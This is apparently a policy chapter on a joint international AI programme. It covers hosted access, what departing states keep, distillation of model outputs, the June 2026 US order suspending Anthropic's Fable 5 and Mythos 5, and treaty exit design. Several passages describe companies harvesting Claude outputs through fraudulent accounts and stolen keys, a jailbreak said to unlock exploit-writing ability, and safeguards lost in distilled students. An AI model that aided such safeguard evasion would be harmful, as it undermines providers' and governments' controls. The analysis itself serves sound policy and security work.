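Each user of a hosted model has a secret code, called a key, which the user's software attaches to every request. The operator's servers check the key, run the request through the model and send back the answer. The operator can cut off one user by cancelling that user's key, or everybody by shutting down the model. Neither step needs the user's cooperation, and both take minutes once the operator has decided whom to exclude.

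Losing access can also have immediate effects. If a tax office has built the model into the software that sorts its letters, the sorting stops. Agents halfway through a long task never finish it. A nuclear power station that loses its supplier can usually run for months on the fuel already in its reactor, but a state can't stockpile a model's answers to questions that haven't come up yet.

When a member leaves, the host still has what it learned from the member's requests. Anthropic required customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how revealing such data can be. One user, probably connected with the Chinese military, thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot had secretly passed his requests to Anthropic's Claude, so an American company received surveillance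 data on one man from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A treaty could require the host to delete a former member's requests, but the former member could not verify the deletion, just as the host could not verify that a state had deleted its copy of the weights.

### What a former user keeps

A departing state keeps every answer it has saved. If its health ministry spent two years using the joint model to look for new drugs, the list of promising compounds remains useful without the model. Software the model wrote keeps running, although the state will need people or another model to repair it. The state also permanently keeps any mathematical proofs the model produced and any knowledge it gained of flaws in a power grid's control system.

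Its people also keep their experience as users. They know how to divide a task among agents, which answers to check and which uses bring savings. Most of this knowledge carries over to other models. A state that has kept its own test questions can quickly find out which replacement model best suits its work.

A state that left would lose any version of the model that the programme had adapted to its data. It would keep the data and could use them to adapt an open-weight model instead. With open models about four months behind closed ones on average in 2026, the step down would be noticeable but modest. Epoch AI compares this gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

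### Learning from the model's answers

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Developers routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A state with hosted access could do it with the joint model and keep the student after leaving the programme.

The newest figures on unauthorised distillation come from Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report gives much larger numbers:

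| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total, although the periods differ. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make the same general accusation against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and date the activity back to at least late 2024. SCSP, an American think tank, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that Anthropic's earlier counts were a provider's allegations that nobody had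 independently verified, and that a narrowing gap between Chinese and American models does not prove that distillation narrowed it.

A member of a joint programme could collect as many answers as Alibaba did without deceiving anyone. If its ministries, universities and companies together sent a million requests a day and saved the answers, they would pass Alibaba's total in about five months. The programme could forbid members to train models on those answers, but it would have trouble telling a state preparing to do so from one that simply used the model a lot.

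The value of such a collection depends on what the answers contain. In an experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open model, with 3 billion weights, on the outputs of three commercial models. They then tested it on school-level word problems and on harder competition mathematics.

| What the student learned from | School problems solved | Competition problems solved |
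|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Commercial models' worked reasoning | 52% to 55% | 12% to 16% |

The worked reasoning helped the student greatly on the easy test but only a little on the hard one. A larger student might have learned more. The student learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full version, but the summaries still helped. A programme could therefore reduce distillation by showing members only answers or summaries, as Anthropic now does, but this would make the model's work harder for them to check.

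*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distilled data mostly gives a developer a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That stage needs a lot of computing power, so a state without it would get less from the data it collected. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* also treats training on a rival's outputs as a way to catch up that is unlikely to let a developer overtake the rival. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* agrees that distillation can help developers catch up faster, but judges that the campaigns Anthropic reported in February had a very mixed impact.

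Anthropic reports a stronger effect in its own research, where distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. A student model could also gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that hardly mentioned either, while the teacher model's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stressing the threat, but it can test its own models more thoroughly than outsiders can. The safest assumption for a joint programme is that a long-standing user will leave with a partial and ageing copy of the model's abilities.

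Cancelling a state's keys may not stop it from distilling the model either. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and the companies in the table reached Claude through intermediaries, false identities and stolen keys. A former member could buy access through a company in a country that still belongs to the programme.

### The American order of June 2026

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies and agencies access to a model called Mythos so they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Anthropic also restricted access to its successor, Mythos 5, because of the model's hacking ability, but opened Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, to the public.

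On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter suspending access to both models for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order applied inside and outside the United States, including to the company's own foreign employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a *deemed export* to that person's country, so an export rule could apply to a foreign engineer in California.

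Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers. It announced this the same day, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed on 13 June that access was off. The company's other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that an American company had warned senior officials about the technique. The company was worried that it gave users unrestricted access to the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic had seen a demonstration and was unimpressed,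 because the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

Access came back in stages:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Selected American organisations |
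| 1 July | The public worldwide | Selected American organisations, with foreign partners to follow |

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The letter also exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, which means Anthropic's foreign engineers had been unable to use their employer's best model for two weeks. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had promised in return, among other things, to proactively look for and address security problems.

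### The disputed legal basis

The Commerce Department used an *is-informed letter*, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never used one to keep a product from all foreigners.

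Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the department require a licence when goods might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The first difficulty is that users of a hosted model receive only its answers, and no technology is transferred to them. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and industry had relied on that advice. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. The second difficulty is the order's reach. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign intelligence services might well want these models,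 but finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. Lutnick based his withdrawal of the order on a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not concede that the department had lacked the power to issue it, so that question remained unsettled and the department could send another letter on the same grounds.

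For a joint programme, how quickly such an order takes effect may matter more than whether it is lawful. A company will usually obey first and let the courts decide, as Anthropic did while objecting publicly. A foreign member could therefore lose access to the model when it needs it, even if it wins the case months later.

### The allies who lost access

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House presumed that the EU would regain access after 30 June. But the end of the order only permitted Anthropic to share Mythos 5 abroad, and the company was still working out with the American government which foreign partners could have it.

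G7 leaders discussed a scheme that month to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. With a list of trusted partners, governments would know in advance whether they would get access. Chatham House warns that such a list would also deepen fears of a security gap between the countries on it and the rest.

Britain's AI Security Institute had long tested leading models before release, under voluntary arrangements with the companies, and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. In early September, Anthropic declined to submit its newest model. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some in Britain feared the US government would become the only one to review frontier AI. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic withheld another model later that month.

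The White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared models with partners, explaining that "they're American companies".

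The US government reversed the request by 11 October, about two and a half weeks after it became public, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that Britain was by then preparing to call for international regulation.

The request to the two companies shows that a government may not even need to issue an order. Anthropic appears to have complied with the request, and a foreign institute with a voluntary arrangement had nothing to enforce. In June, OpenAI had also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

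### A recall that was neither selective nor predictable

The June order worked as a recall. Within about a day, users around the world had lost access to two models that no government could have recalled if Anthropic had published the weights.

It was far less successful at choosing whom to exclude. The government wanted to stop foreigners but also cut off every American customer, because Anthropic knew its users by their accounts and payments and had no reliable record of their nationality. The fraudulent accounts of the same summer showed a similar weakness, since the company struggled to keep out even users it had already banned. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

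A joint programme could be more selective by issuing accounts only through an office in each member state. If a state left, the programme would cancel that office's accounts. It would still have to decide whether the departing state's citizens who worked elsewhere, including those on the programme's own staff, could keep their access. A rule as broad as the June order could shut most researchers out of an international laboratory, because most of them would be foreigners in the host country.

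More precise controls would be fairer to everyone else, but they would also make it easier for a host to use access as a threat against a single ally. Because the June order also affected American users, the government had a strong reason to end it quickly, and it restored access for selected American organisations first. A host that could switch off one country at a time would do itself much less harm.

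Users also could not have predicted the order. The Trump administration had criticised its predecessor's export rules for AI, and an executive order of 2 June had asked companies only for voluntary tests before release. The government never published the letter, and it then changed its position twice in 18 days.

### Whether the suspension damaged trust

Cameron Kerry was the acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked details of American surveillance. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the June order repeated the mistake of that period by treating allies as adversaries. In 2013 President Obama reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. Foreign customers looked for alternatives to American technology,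 and Europe's highest court later struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

Kerry expects the order to push allies further towards their own AI. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's senior official for technology sovereignty, called the order another wake-up call for Europe. Kerry also counts about 135 publicly funded national AI projects in 46 countries, but this does not measure the order's effect, since many of them began earlier for reasons of industry, language or defence. After the Snowden disclosures, though, European companies and governments kept buying large amounts of American cloud services despite their distrust.

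In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) thinks Europeans overreacted. On this view, US officials hastily imposed export controls after an alleged jailbreak because they had no other tool. A government that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive options than ordering some of its most profitable companies to turn customers away.

This is a good argument about Washington's motives, and the fact that Americans lost access too supports it. It is less reassuring about the risk, because an interruption caused by haste harms a hospital that depends on a hosted model as much as one meant as a threat. Haste may even be the more likely cause, since it can interrupt access without anyone expecting to benefit.

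Reiners and Kerry largely agree on what the United States should do. Kerry wants cooperation with trusted partners and clear laws, and Reiners wants Washington to guarantee Europeans access to its AI. The EU's top digital official, Roberto Viola, had already made guaranteed access to chips and models his first request when he went to Washington to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. He came home without even an informal promise. Reiners adds that Europeans may find it hard to resist Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and which no foreign government can switch off.

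### Nuclear fuel from Angarsk and Eurodif

Governments have previously tried to share the product of a sensitive technology without sharing the technology itself. In 2007 Russia and Kazakhstan founded the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in Siberia. Shareholders are entitled to enrichment services for their power stations but may not see the Russian centrifuges, much as members with hosted access would receive a model's answers but not its weights. Armenia and Ukraine later took 10 per cent stakes, the same size as Kazakhstan's, and Russia kept the rest.

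Since 2010 Russia has also kept a reserve of about 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk as a guarantee for states outside the centre. This is enough for roughly two full loads of a large reactor. If a state loses its supply for political reasons and meets the safeguards conditions, the director general of the IAEA can ask Russia to release fuel for it. An international official therefore decides whether a state qualifies, but the uranium stays in Russia until delivery.

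The scheme's weak point is its dependence on Russia, which invaded Ukraine, one of the centre's shareholders, in 2014 and again on a much larger scale in 2022. Ukraine had by then spent years building up a second supplier, the American company Westinghouse, which protected its power stations better than a share in Angarsk could. A country cut off by Russia could also apply to the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which opened in 2017 and has held uranium since 2019.

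Iran's experience with Eurodif was worse. Eurodif, a French-led company, built a large enrichment plant in the Rhône valley in the 1970s. The Shah's government lent $1 billion for it and took an indirect stake that entitled Iran to about a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new rulers cancelled much of the country's nuclear programme and stopped paying. They later asked for the uranium, and France refused. Under a 1991 settlement, Iran got its loan back with interest and kept its shares, but it never received any enriched uranium.

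Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that they cannot rely on foreign fuel. In 2005 Russia offered to enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil, but Iran would not give up its own plant. Reliable deliveries from Eurodif might not have changed this, since Iran broke its side of the contract first and began secret centrifuge work in the 1980s, probably not only for electricity. But the refusal to deliver gave Iran's government an argument that other countries found hard to dismiss.

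In an AI programme, a share in the company would give a state a claim to money, and possibly to nothing else. A member that paid for a tenth of the computing would therefore want the treaty to guarantee it a tenth of the service, and to set out what happens to that guarantee if its government changes or misses a payment.

### Guarantees that a programme could offer

The simplest safeguard is notice before suspension. With 60 days' warning, a member could move its hospitals and tax offices to another model. The programme would have to limit use during that time, because a state that expected to lose the model would have good reason to collect its answers. Anthropic observed Alibaba making nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. At that rate, a departing state would collect about 360 million during the four months' notice that Finke recommends. Capping use at the state's daily average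 over the previous year would let ordinary services continue and greatly reduce the number of answers it could collect before leaving.

A notice requirement could not apply in an emergency, because the programme would have to shut a model down within hours if testers found it was helping people make a biological weapon. But a broad emergency exception would not have helped Anthropic's foreign customers in June, when the American government also believed it faced an urgent danger. The treaty could let the host suspend a model at once, but only for all users, including its own, and only for a week unless the members voted to extend it. A host that wanted to punish one ally would then also have to cut off its own companies.

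Longer suspensions, and any that singled out one member, could require a joint decision. If Forethought's plan required two thirds of the votes, the United States could not suspend anyone with its 52 per cent alone, and would have only 67 per cent even with the support of all eight other founders. The other members would hold 48 per cent between them, so they could never suspend the United States.

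A vote would bind the programme, but the company that ran the data centre would still have to obey the host's laws. The host could agree in the treaty to exempt the service from its export controls, as governments often exempt international organisations from some national rules. The exemption would be more secure in a statute than in a minister's letter, but a host determined to break the treaty could still send the police to the data centre.

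Hosting the model in several states addresses that danger but requires spare computers. For full service to survive the loss of any one site, a programme with two sites would have to pay for twice the capacity it normally used, because each site would need enough computers for the whole load. With three sites it would need one and a half times the normal capacity, and with five, one and a quarter. The spare computers could run experiments until they were needed. But each additional site would give another government the chance to seize the decrypted weights.

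Sites abroad might also be subject to the host's law. The June letter also required a licence for *re-exports*, which are transfers of American-controlled goods or technology from one foreign country to another. If an American company had built the joint model, the US government could claim the right to stop a data centre in Canada from serving users in Germany. The Canadian site would protect those users' access only if its operator was willing and legally able to refuse.

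The closest equivalent to the fuel reserve at Angarsk would be an older model. The programme could deposit the weights of a model about six months old with a neutral body, along with enough computers to run it, and let that body run it for any member in good standing that had lost access. Outsiders would by then have open models of similar quality, so the programme would give away little if the weights leaked. Members could use those open models too, but the reserve would already work with their software, which they could confirm by testing the switch every year.

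## Whether limiting what a leaver keeps makes members stay

A joint AI programme can use compartments, delays, joint custody and hosted access to reduce what a state takes home. It might also hope that these restrictions will discourage members from leaving in the first place. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A state compares what it would get by staying with what it would get by leaving.
2. Whatever it can keep after exit makes leaving more attractive.
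3. Restrictions reduce what it can keep.
4. Restrictions therefore make members more likely to stay.

Most restrictions also make membership worth less, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises, though they are reasonable. A delay gives members older results. Compartments slow the research and, judging by studies of wartime secrecy and the China Initiative, may lower its quality. Hosted access exposes members to the risk of being cut off.

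### When a restriction keeps a member in

Let *B* be the value to a state of staying in the programme, after subtracting its contributions. Let *R* be the value of what it would keep after leaving. Let *A* be what it would gain from acting freely, for instance by training larger models than the treaty allows. The state leaves when

*A* + *R* > *B*

A restriction makes staying relatively more attractive only if it lowers *R* by more than it lowers *B*. The table uses invented numbers, with *A* fixed at 50.

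| Restriction | *B* | *R* | *A* + *R* | What the state does | It would stay if *A* were at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 110 | Leaves | 40 |
| Moderate | 85 | 30 | 80 | Stays | 55 |
| Severe | 65 | 20 | 70 | Leaves | 45 |

The moderate restriction takes 30 from *R* and only 15 from *B*, which is enough to keep the state in. Tightening it takes another 10 from *R* but another 20 from *B*, and the state leaves again. Real restrictions may well follow this pattern. A programme can withhold files without reducing *B* much, but most of what then remains in *R* is the experience of the state's own scientists. Reducing that means keeping them away from the work, which is much of what the state joined for.

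The last column shows that the moderate restriction changes the decision only for states whose *A* lies between 40 and 55. Suppose the programme has nine members, and *A* is 50 for one of them and 30 for the other eight. Those eight would have stayed anyway, and the restriction leaves each of them 15 worse off, or 120 in total. As a group, they gain only if keeping the ninth member is worth more than 120 to them.

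A severe restriction could still make sense as damage limitation. The state in the example leaves with 20 instead of 60, which matters if it is likely to become hostile. The other members bear the burden of this protection every year, whether or not anyone leaves.

The programme could also keep the state by offering it more. If *B* rose from 100 to 115 and *R* stayed at 60, the state would stay even without any restriction. The extra 15 would have to come from benefits that end on exit, such as computing time or future profits, because extra training for the state's scientists would raise *R* too. Offering more costs money but doesn't slow the research.

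Nobody has measured these quantities for a real programme, and a government may not weigh them as the inequality assumes. Turkey accepted Russian missiles in 2019 despite a clear warning that it would lose its F-35s. A new government might also leave to keep an election promise, regardless of what its scientists could take home.

### How members might respond

Members may react to a restriction in ways that change *A* and *B*, for example by withholding their best people. A government that expects to see only part of the research has less reason to send its leading scientists, and each member's *B* depends on whom the others send. In the example, if all the members held back some of their best people and this lowered each member's *B* by 10, *B* would be 75 under the moderate restriction. The state would then leave, because *A* + *R* is 80.

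A member state could also respond by building a national programme as insurance. The American order of June 2026 strengthened calls in Europe for home-grown AI, and a restrictive joint programme could have the same effect on its own members. A national laboratory raises *A* because it makes a state better able to manage alone. If *A* rose from 50 to 60, the moderate restriction would no longer keep the state from leaving. The laboratory would also compete with the joint programme for chips and engineers.

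A small backup could instead make a government more willing to rely on the joint model for everything else, because it would know its hospitals could survive a cutoff. Much depends on whether members trust the programme. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if a leading state credibly promises to share, a recipient may do better to cut its own AI investment than to enter an expensive race.

Some states may refuse to join at all. Dennis and colleagues expect governments to stay out of an AI agreement if they think it would hold back their own industry. They also point to the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries earn emission credits from projects in poorer ones. Many technology transfers under it came with restrictive intellectual property terms, which made it hard for recipients to adapt green technology to local conditions. A member that received an AI model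 but could not retrain it in its own language would face a similar problem.

*A* can also rise for reasons unrelated to the programme, for example when a member's AI companies grow. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* examines which concessions persuade a state with growing power to join an agreement. A restriction that keeps such a member in today may no longer do so in five years, and the others would then have to offer it better terms or let it leave.

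### If the leading state breaks its promises

The leading state might also cause trouble by breaking its word. Dennis and colleagues warn that if states at the frontier of AI went back on a promise to share, the recipients could end up more vulnerable and dependent than before. A country that expected to receive joint models might by then have closed its own laboratory and let its engineers move abroad.

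Recipients have reason to be sceptical. Dennis and colleagues point to the United Nations target for rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid. Only five of 31 donor countries exceeded it in 2023. The comparison is a little harsh because the target was never a binding treaty obligation, but no court could force a major power to deliver on an AI treaty either.

Retained benefits protect a member in this situation. With no restriction, the state in the example could get 110 by leaving, so its partners must offer it at least that much to keep it. Under the severe restriction, they need to offer only 70. If the state has also closed its laboratory and its *A* has fallen to 10, an offer of 30 is enough. A leading state could then demand votes or trade concessions, and the programme would look stable because nobody left.

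Being able to leave also gives members influence. *Flexibility in International Agreements*, by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, used the loss of its support and money to press both organisations to change, and later rejoined them. A smaller state in an AI programme has less money to withdraw, so its threat to leave depends more on what it could do alone. In Stafford and Trager's model, a similar threat helps keep the leader sharing.

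### Why retained benefits may persuade a state to join

A state has to decide whether to join before it can decide whether to stay. Suppose its own programme would be worth 50, and membership would be worth 85 if its partners kept their promises. It would close its own laboratory on joining, so if they broke their promises it would have only *R*. If *p* is the chance of a broken promise, the state should join when

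85 × (1 − *p*) + *R* × *p* ≥ 50

If *R* is 30, the state joins as long as it puts *p* at no more than about 64 per cent. If *R* is 10, the limit falls to about 47 per cent. A government that thought its partners were as likely as not to let it down would therefore join if *R* were 30 but not if it were 10.

The European Union's exit clause, Article 50, shows that states can want a right to leave before they become full members. The countries about to join in the 2004 enlargement campaigned for the clause, with support from Britain and Denmark, as a safeguard against later policies they might not want, according to research cited in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020). The clause guaranteed a right to leave and did not cover keeping benefits, but the motive was similar.

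Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. It should bring in more states and let them agree to more demanding commitments, because each can get out if the treaty goes badly. But if exit is easy, states that expect their partners to leave will invest less in the agreement, and some will leave as soon as a commitment becomes inconvenient. In an AI programme, members might refuse to pay for a shared cluster that takes three years to build if a partner could leave with the results after one year.

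The economists Richardson and Stähler reach a related conclusion with a mathematical model in which the degree of cooperation affects how likely a state is to leave. Because states can leave, it is best in the model to cooperate less at the start. Full cooperation is never the best choice, but neither are terms so cautious that no state would ever leave. If the model applies to AI, a programme that tries to prevent every exit gives up useful cooperation.

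### Research on treaties and exit

Research on treaties gives some idea of what governments accept. Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) used a random sample of 142 treaties, of which Helfer reports that 60 per cent had an exit clause, usually with a notice period of six or twelve months. Finke's comparison of notice periods uses these agreements. Human rights treaties almost always had an exit clause, while more than half of the security agreements did not. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), Koremenos puts the share of agreements with an exit clause at 70 per cent in a later sample. Only about 6 per cent of that sample had no exit clause, escape clause (which lets a state temporarily suspend some duties) or end date.

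Koremenos and Nau also found that notice periods were longer in treaties with an *enforcement problem*, where members are tempted to cheat while others comply. Waiting periods, during which nobody may leave, were longer in treaties with a *commitment problem*, where a government worries that it or its successors will later want to abandon a policy it now favours. A joint AI programme would have both problems, since a member could secretly use shared methods for its own project, and a future government could cancel its funding. If its founders followed this pattern, they would probably choose a longer notice period than Finke's four months and add a waiting period of a few years.

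These findings describe what negotiators wrote, and most of the sampled treaties had only two parties. To see whether exit terms affect willingness to sign, Peacock and colleagues studied 619 environmental treaties, each with at least three parties. Between 2004 and 2014, the odds of another state signing were more than ten times as high for treaties that required over 12 months' notice of withdrawal as for those that required exactly 12. Longer notice makes leaving harder, so this result seems to favour restriction, but there is too little evidence to base a treaty's design on it. Only about 2 per cent of the treaties, roughly a dozen, required more than 12 months' notice, and in the previous decade long notice periods made signing less likely.

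In the same study, states were much less likely to sign treaties that allowed sanctions for non-compliance, and more likely to sign those that let members opt out of particular rules or modify the treaty later. They also preferred exit clauses like those they had already accepted elsewhere. A clause that made a departing state forfeit its research would be unfamiliar to most treaty lawyers, and might put some governments off for that reason alone.

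The evidence on enforcement is mixed. Bernauer et al. examined more than 200 environmental treaties and found that monitoring and enforcement did not reduce participation, but very specific obligations did. Offers of assistance raised participation substantially, which gives some support to attracting members with better benefits. But environmental treaties are an imperfect guide, because a state that stays out still benefits from cleaner air. An AI programme can exclude outsiders from most of what it produces, so it has more to offer those who join.

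None of this research directly measures what a state keeps after leaving, but research on investment treaties comes closest. In these treaties, two governments promise to protect each other's investors, and a *sunset clause* extends that protection for existing investments, often for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends. Negotiators meant these clauses to bind the countries that receive the investment. Wu (2024) examined 473 such treaties across 112 countries and 50 years. Countries that ranked higher on measures of national performance were more likely to end a treaty on their own when its sunset clause was longer.

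Wu suggests that a long sunset period can benefit a host country whose reputation has improved. Existing investors remain protected during that period, so the government may be able to leave the treaty without driving them away. This fits the premise that retained benefits make leaving easier, even when the clause that preserves them was written to discourage it. The finding is a correlation, though, and investors' confidence is very different from a training method that a state might keep after leaving a research programme.

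### When a programme should let a leaver keep more

The case for high retention is strongest for safety research that adds little to a model's abilities, because a former member's use of it also protects the others. Restricting it would remove that protection and lower *B* for every member. The restriction would also do little to keep a state in, since few governments would stay just to receive advice on incident reporting.

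A programme should also let a departing state keep much of what it has where a restriction would hardly reduce *R*, as with results that outsiders will soon match. Forcing the state to give these up would protect very little and could still deter a government from joining.

Generous terms are most valuable at the beginning, when the programme needs members and has few secrets. It could let departing states keep all its early results and restrict later ones as the models become more dangerous. The founding treaty would need to set out this change and apply it only to new results. Otherwise, members could reasonably regard the tighter rules as the broken promise they had feared.

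The programme should not give individual members the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, even if a hesitant state refuses to join as a result. The harm from one stolen or misused copy could far exceed the value of anything that state would have contributed.
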